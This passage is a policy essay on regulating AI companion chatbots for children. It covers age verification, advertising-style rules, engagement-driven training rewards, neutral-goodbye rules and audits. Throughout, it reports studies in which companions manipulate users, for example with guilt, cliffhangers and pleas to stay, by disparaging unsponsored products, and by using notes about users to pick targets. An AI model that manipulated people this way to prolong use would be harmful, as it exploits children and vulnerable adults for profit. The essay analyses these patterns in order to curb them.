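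Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does. The federal government may now push courts to decide. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on grounds of free speech and interstate commerce. An executive order can't override a state law as an act of Congress can, so the task force would have to win these challenges in court.

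Age checks create a privacy problem for everyone, including adults. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that adults who want the restricted features may have to prove their age. People tell companions things they have told nobody else, and an identity check could discourage them or link what they say to their name. New York's requirements for deletion and for an alternative to government identification reduce this risk, but the alternative could be a facial scan, which some people would like even less.

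California relies first on an age range that the phone or computer's operating system sends to the app, so the companion's maker may never need to see an identity document. The company may need another method when someone uses a web browser. According to Eichen and Leong, the state's proposed regulations would let the company estimate age from the user's face, check an official identity document, or use cryptography to learn only whether the person is under 18. The cryptographic method would protect privacy best. But the operating system would send the wrong age range if a parent set up a tablet as an adult's and then handed it to a six-year-old, and the companion would treat the child as an adult.

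## Which advertising safeguards should carry over to companions?

California's new law caps the minutes a child can spend with a companion, requires labels on advertisements and applies mainly to users under 18. Television regulators tried time limits, age limits and separating advertisements from programs decades ago, but those rules dealt with commercials, which most children eventually learn to recognize. A child who believes that a robot is sad to see her go may never realize that anyone is trying to influence her. A useful test of each advertising rule is therefore whether it still works when the user never notices the persuasion.

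A cap on advertising minutes protects a child even if she doesn't know what a commercial is, because she sees fewer of them. A label protects her only if she notices it, understands it and acts on it. A rule that works without the user recognizing persuasion may still be easy to evade, hard to enforce or too burdensome for people who don't need it.

| Advertising rule | Incapacity it answers | Equivalent for companions | Where the equivalence fails | Works if unnoticed? |
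|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate advertisements from programmes | Telling the two apart | Keep paid messages out of the companion's speech | A plea to stay is part of the conversation | Only if it removes the message |
| No host-selling | Doubting a character the child likes | The companion may not sell or promote anything | It doesn't cover requests for time | Yes |
| Limit advertising minutes | Resisting repeated appeals | Limit sessions and daily use | Children can switch accounts or apps, and pressure can fill the permitted time | Yes |
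| Disclose advertising | Knowing who is speaking and why | Say that it is a machine and what the company gains | The user must understand the notice and remember it | No |
| Protect children below a set age | Understanding persuasive intent | Apply stricter rules to users below that age | It needs age checks and misses vulnerable adults | Yes, if the age is right |

### Separating advertising from conversation

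Broadcasters could put a bumper between a cartoon and a commercial because different people made them. A companion can tell a story, praise a child's drawing and recommend a toy horse in the same voice, sometimes in the same sentence, which can leave no gap for a bumper. An app with a screen can at least show paid messages in a labeled box outside the chat. A plush toy has no screen, so it would have to announce its own advertisements.

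Some commercial influence is hard to label because it has no clear beginning or end. According to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Youth AI Privacy Act, a Senate bill introduced by Ed Markey, warns that chatbot advertising "may subtly steer users toward certain products based on how the model was trained". In Salvi and colleagues' ebook experiment, the chatbot promoted sponsored books partly by finding fault with the others. A "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't tell users that criticism of the other books is also promotional.

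Markey's bill would ban all advertising to minors in chatbots. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes most of the new restrictions, objects that advertising pays for free services and that poorer families would lose most. It would instead require chatbots to disclose paid content, as search engines do. But in the same paper, ITIF calls warning labels and disclosures "mostly ineffective" and says that children don't always understand them. That is a good reason to prefer the ban for young children, even though the service would then need another source of funding.

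### A companion that may not sell

The host-selling rule adapts more easily. On television it applied only around the character's own programme. A companion is in effect always on air, so the equivalent rule is that it may not sell or promote anything to a child at any time. This rule would have stopped Cayla from praising Disney films and Miko 3 from offering subscriber-only stories to a child whose parents hadn't subscribed.

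Existing laws are narrower. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's text of a law that takes effect in January 2027, targets purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", and California uses nearly the same words. This wording may not cover a companion that says "I know a great Barbie story" and then opens a payment page, because the companion has not mentioned the relationship.

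Investigators could check compliance with a full ban by reading the company's contracts and asking the companion about toys a few thousand times to see which brands come up. A company might technically comply by moving the offer to a button below the chat, or by having the companion chat happily about a cartoon character whose dolls the company sells. The second tactic would be hard to stop, because a toy modelled on a licensed character promotes that character just by being fun to play with.

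A ban on host-selling would also stop a companion from recommending another book to a child who has just finished one and may want to hear about more. Allowing unpaid recommendations would preserve this use, but regulators would then need to know who had paid for which recommendations. Even a perfect host-selling rule would not stop a companion from pleading with a child to stay.

### Limits on time

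Nobody can count the minutes of advertising in a conversation that mixes friendship with persuasion, so lawmakers have limited total conversation time. California's default limits are an hour per session and two hours a day, and they apply whether or not the child understands why the app stops.

A teenager may want to get around a daily limit, however. ITIF points out that children can create extra accounts or borrow a parent's or friend's. California's law leaves an easier route, because the limit in the text on GovBuddy applies to chatbots "under the operator's control". A teenager who has used up two hours on one company's app can therefore open another's. These objections are much stronger for a 15-year-old with a phone than for a five-year-old with a talking bear, who can't open a second account.

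ITIF also argues that government limits undermine parents, who know their own children. California lets parents change the limits. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Newsom said at the signing that parents "can't compete with the engineering". A protective default respects both points, because parents who care about the setting can change it and children whose parents never open the settings still get some protection.

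A time limit does not restrict how a companion behaves before time runs out. Under a two-hour daily limit, a company could still reward its companion for filling both hours every day. A limit can also interrupt a conversation that a distressed teenager needs to finish, so it should allow time to end the conversation properly or to pass the teenager to a person who can help.

### Notices, and who can use them

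All 12 state laws compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs companies little and restricts very little. It is also the rule that most clearly fails the test, because young children often misunderstand labels, and labels did little even for the educated adults in the ebook experiment.

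A better notice would say what the company gains, for example that it earns more when children talk longer. The Fanta study suggests that stating the purpose can help 12- to 14-year-olds. For younger children, the notice should go to someone who can use it, such as a parent. A weekly message could report how long the child talked and how often the companion kept going after the child tried to leave. Radesky and colleagues also advise families to talk regularly about the "profit motives of AI technology". This seems more promising than a pop-up, but nobody has shown that it protects children from a companion they love.

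Besides its notice, Washington requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human to anyone, including a user who asks. This is more useful than the notice because it helps people who have some doubt but can't settle it themselves, though it doesn't help a child who never thinks to ask.

### An age limit for one user

An age limit is much more practical for companions than it was for television, because a companion usually has one user at a time, but the company has to know who that user is.

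ITIF proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a device. Apps would look for the flag and would not need to check anyone's identity. This is good for privacy, but apps would mistake a child for an adult if the parents never switched it on. California lets companies protect every user as a child, though an adult may then get an unnecessarily cautious companion. Washington's approach is even simpler for companions aimed at children, because its stricter rules apply to any companion "directed to minors", whether or not the company knows a user's age. The maker of a plush dinosaur, for example, already knows that children will play with it and doesn't need to scan their faces to check.

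Most of the new American rules apply to users under 18, a much higher cutoff than in the old advertising proposals, and so treat a six-year-old much like a 17-year-old. That makes sense for sexual content, but it would be better to relax the rules on memory and daily limits in stages, as California has begun to do for the memory settings of 16- and 17-year-olds.

### A persuader that learns

Television advertisers showed everyone the same few versions of a commercial, so a regulator could watch what children had watched. The commercial also didn't change when a child looked away. A companion can write a different appeal for each child, and training can favour the appeals that work. If a law forbids one appeal, training with the same reward may produce another, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking chatbot's false claims.

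According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*, a survey of American bills, the first chatbot laws focused on disclosure and basic safety protocols, while bills introduced in 2026 often also restrict "engagement optimization". These restrictions could apply to the reward used in training, the training data, what the companion says when a user is leaving, or the company's internal records.

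### Keeping engagement out of the reward

The most direct measure would forbid companies from training companions for minors on conversation length, return visits or predictions of either. It passes the test easily because it removes the reason for the persuasion rather than relying on the child to resist it.

According to Senator Markey's summary, his *Youth AI Privacy Act* would ban features that encourage minors to spend time on a chatbot, such as push alerts. Representative Balint's *Addictive Design Act* would stop companies from giving minors access to chatbots with addictive design features. A court would have to decide whether behavior a model learned in training counts as a "feature", so the law would be clearer if it named the training reward.

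*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes training reward models on experts' judgements of whether a reply supports a young user's agency, instead of on whether the user liked it. It also proposes testing whether young people solve problems as well or better once the AI is gone. Experts would disagree about some replies, and a long-term test is expensive, but these measures at least track something a parent might want. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests, more mildly, that companies might have to prioritize measures of wellbeing "alongside engagement". That could change very little if wellbeing counts for only a small share of the reward. In the worked example based on the MIT storytelling robot, the robot kept choosing thrilling sentences over instructive ones until learning made up at least a fifth of the reward.

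To check compliance, an inspector would need to see the training code, the labels and the instructions to human raters. Even then, a company could replace time spent with a proxy, such as a "curiosity" score from a model that rates replies highly when they end in a cliffhanger. The companion would learn the same tricks, even though the code never mentioned time.

An inspector could test whether a new reward is a proxy for engagement by comparing it with an older engagement model like Chai's. Both models would score several thousand pairs of replies, and the inspector would count how often they score the same reply higher. Some agreement doesn't show that the reward is a proxy, because a clear or funny reply is both better and more likely to get an answer. The most informative cases are those where a good reply should end the conversation. If a child says she is going to bed and the "curiosity"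 score nearly always favours the reply that would keep her up, the score is measuring engagement.

A company could also keep engagement out of the training reward but use it to choose between finished versions. For example, it could train ten versions of a companion on harmless goals, test them on children and release the one that holds their attention longest. If each winner lengthened conversations by 8%, they would be 47% longer after five releases ($1.08^5 \approx 1.47$). Meta's researchers did something related when they used a prediction of whether users would continue the conversation to help choose training examples, but kept it out of reinforcement learning. A rule would therefore have to cover every use of engagement to build or select the product, not only its use in the reward.

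### Barring training on children's conversations

Markey's bill would also prohibit companies from training models on minors' personal data. The senator's office says a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously. The People-First Chatbot Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bar training on minors' chat logs too, according to EPIC, a privacy group that helped draft the model legislation for it. The final version of the rules China drafted in 2025 includes a weaker safeguard. Since July 2026, companies there have needed separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, as explained in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

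Such a ban protects privacy and would make it harder for a company to discover which appeals work on seven-year-olds. In *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, Todd Grindal, who runs the education division of the research institute SRI, argues that limits on data collection could also reduce the incentive to maximize engagement. They might, but a company that sells subscriptions would still profit from children's attachment to its companion, even if it learned nothing from them.

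The ban on using children's data also leaves a large gap, because a company can train a companion on adults' conversations, reward it for keeping adults talking, and then offer it to children. The companion will have learned to use hints and cliffhangers without any child's data. The company could also generate its own data by having one language model play a child and another play the companion, much as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated users.

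Companies would need to keep records of where their training data came from. An auditor could test those records by posing as a child, using some odd but harmless phrases in conversation and later searching the training files for them. This would catch a company that carelessly copied the chats into its training data, but not one that discarded the words and kept a table showing which kinds of reply made children stay. The ban should therefore cover statistics drawn from children's chats as well as the chats themselves.

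A rule against training companions on children's conversations should also have an exception for safety work. A companion that has never learned from children's speech may be worse at recognizing a frightened child, so a company may need to use some conversations, with consent and under supervision. Companies could stretch this exception to cover almost anything unless they had to keep the safety data away from the people who train the companion to be engaging.

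### A neutral reply to a goodbye

An exit rule covers only the moment when a user tries to leave, but it covers that moment well. Oregon bars a chatbot from generating a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to stop, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington's broader text covers simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete an account.

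In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, hinting to adults that they would miss something kept them talking much more effectively than guilt did. A hint such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" simulates no distress, so a rule against simulating distress wouldn't cover it. Washington's separate rule against statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" might, but a prosecutor would have to show that the statement was designed to do that.

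China's rule prohibits companies from obstructing a user's exit, whether or not they use emotional appeals to do it. They must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not use continued interaction to keep the user there. This covers guilt, hints and chatbots that ignore the goodbye. The rule applies to users of every age, but the fines are small, up to about $15,000 in serious cases and $30,000 where someone's life or health has suffered.

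A neutral goodbye can still be warm, as in "Bye! Have fun at football." A developer could write fifty such replies by hand and have the companion choose one at random, so that no training reward influenced what it said. The wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 tests, so the standard is achievable. The rule needs one exception, because a teenager who writes "goodbye forever" may be in danger and should get more than a cheerful farewell.

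This is the easiest of the four measures to check, because anyone with an account can say goodbye and read the reply. If 1% of an app's farewells were manipulative, 300 independent tests would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. The testers would need accounts with weeks of history as well as new ones, because a companion may treat an attached user differently. In *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation criticized the state's bill as vague and asked for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements". A rule about the reply to a goodbye could meet that request better than a ban on flattery or manipulation.

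A company could follow a rule about how companions respond to goodbyes and still pressure children to stay or return. The companion could begin a cliffhanger two minutes before the child usually leaves, or send a notification ten minutes afterwards. A robot could say a neutral goodbye while its face droops and its voice cracks. Many small children also leave without saying anything, so the rule would never apply to them. Testers should record what the companion does in the minutes before and after the child leaves, including its face and voice.

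### Audits of rewards and A/B tests

Outsiders can learn a lot about companion apps without a company's help. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) turned known manipulative design patterns into a list of questions and used it to examine the apps' interfaces. But outsiders see only the finished product, so *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* left open what had produced the farewells it studied.

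California will require independent audits of a company's policies, controls and testing of its safety measures, but the law doesn't mention rewards or A/B tests. Auditors may see all documents "reasonably necessary" for their work, so they might ask for records of both, though a company could object that they aren't necessary. The company can also forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The public gets a high-level summary, and the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it.

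A more useful audit would begin with how the company decides what to release. Auditors would check what the reward contains, which measures appear on the engineers' dashboards and which result decided each of the last ten A/B tests. They would analyze children's conversations separately from adults', and the longest conversations as well as the average, since Chai's average left out conversations of more than 100 messages. They would also compare the current companion with a version trained without any engagement objective. If children talk twice as long with the current one, the company should be able to explain what children get from the extra time.

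Here too, a company could easily comply in form only, by calling its engagement measure "conversation quality", deciding on releases in unrecorded meetings or choosing an auditor who knows little about machine learning. Independence rules don't fully solve this, because California lets the company choose and pay the auditor, although the fee can't depend on the findings. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* lists two policy options that would help: controlled access for outside researchers, and protection for whistleblowers, since an engineer usually knows what a measure called "quality" is really for.

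Lawmakers could adopt the exit rule first of the four measures, because it is cheap and easy to test. The limit on rewards would do more good but can't be enforced without audits. A ban on training with children's conversations is worth having for privacy, but on its own it would do the least to stop a companion from pressuring a child.

### What restrictions could cost

A tutor has to hold a child's attention. A strict ban on rewarding engagement would have prohibited the MIT storytelling robot, even though it helped children learn new words. China excludes learning and education services from its rules, but such an exemption encourages toy makers to call every talking toy educational. They already have a reason to do so, since most parents in Common Sense Media's poll wanted an AI toy to help their child learn.

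Radesky and colleagues offer a better dividing line. They think rapport should serve a specific goal, such as effective tutoring, and a product should never try to build attachment for its own sake. A regulator could allow a reward for attention during a lesson if the company also measures what the child learned, and forbid it after the lesson ends. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of parents' and experts' views, supports a similar distinction. Participants worried more when an AI started, escalated or dominated a conversation beyond what the young person had intended. By that standard, extending a fractions lesson is more worrying when the child wanted to stop than when the child wants more time.

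Warmth may also help lonely teenagers. Grindal notes that some use companions to rehearse awkward conversations or talk through a bad day, and ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. Some have nobody else to talk to late at night. New York's ban on emotional appeals and on using personal matters from earlier sessions could take away part of what they value. A ban on rewarding companions for the time users spend with them would not, because a companion can be kind without an incentive to prolong the conversation. In the week-long loneliness study described earlier, people felt better after fixed 15-minute sessions.

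The sharpest disagreement is over whether to ban companions for minors altogether. In November 2025, a coalition that included Jonathan Haidt's group The Anxious Generation and the children's advocacy group Fairplay said that minors should not use humanlike companions at all, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argued the same month that bans would block legitimate uses and often cover general chatbots too. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that regulation should address missing guardrails, engagement-driven design and damage to social development together, and that the word "ban" misdescribes such proposals.

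Opponents also warn that children often get around bans, and some may end up using worse products. This is plausible because companions differ so much. In De Freitas and colleagues' tests, the most manipulative app pressured departing users more than four times as often as Chai did, so a teenager who lost access to a less manipulative app could be worse off with its replacement. But there is little direct evidence of how many would switch, and the argument hardly applies to a four-year-old, who can't go online and order a different toy. The case for keeping humanlike companions away from children is therefore much stronger for preschoolers than for 16-year-olds.

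### Rules for everyone

A rule based on capacity needs a way to identify people who lack it. Age is a rough but simple guide for children, but there is no equivalent for adults. Few adults would agree to a cognitive test before opening an app, and the test would miss a breakdown that happened a few months later.

A company could try to recognize vulnerable adults from their conversations. China's draft rules told companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains. These assessments could prompt helpful reminders, but they would also give the company a list of the users who find it hardest to leave. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot used similar notes about users to choose whom to manipulate. If a law requires companies to detect dependence, it should also require them to keep the results out of the systems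 that train and personalize the companion.

Rules that cover all users avoid this problem and the need for most age checks. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is model legislation from three consumer and privacy groups that aims to make chatbots safer for everyone. North Carolina's SB 624 would give platforms a duty of loyalty to their users, including a duty to prevent emotional dependence, according to ExcelinEd's *Safeguarding Students from AI Companions* (2026). In Washington, The Nexus of Privacy asked lawmakers to extend the ban on manipulative techniques to adults because "many adults are vulnerable too" (*HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). Saha and colleagues similarly argue that systems designed to protect the users least able to protect themselves tend to be safer for everybody.

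Universal rules restrict people who don't need protection, so they should burden those people little. Most adults lose nothing from a neutral goodbye, but a two-hour daily limit could deprive a housebound adult of a pleasant evening, and a ban on romance would remove the product that some adults are paying for. Those last two restrictions belong in rules for children or in settings that an adult can choose. ITIF also warns that broad duties of care are vague and lead to lawsuits. That objection applies more to a general duty to prevent dependence than to a specific rule about goodbyes.

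Some adults will want even the goodbye rule relaxed. Someone who has designed a jealous boyfriend may enjoy hearing him object when they leave. The law could let adults turn on such objections in the settings, outside the conversation, so that the character can't talk them into it. Someone as confused as Thongbue Wongbandue might still turn them on. But he also asked the chatbot several times whether it was real. A rule like Washington's would have required Meta to take reasonable measures to stop it from saying yes, even if nobody had established his age or diagnosed his dementia.
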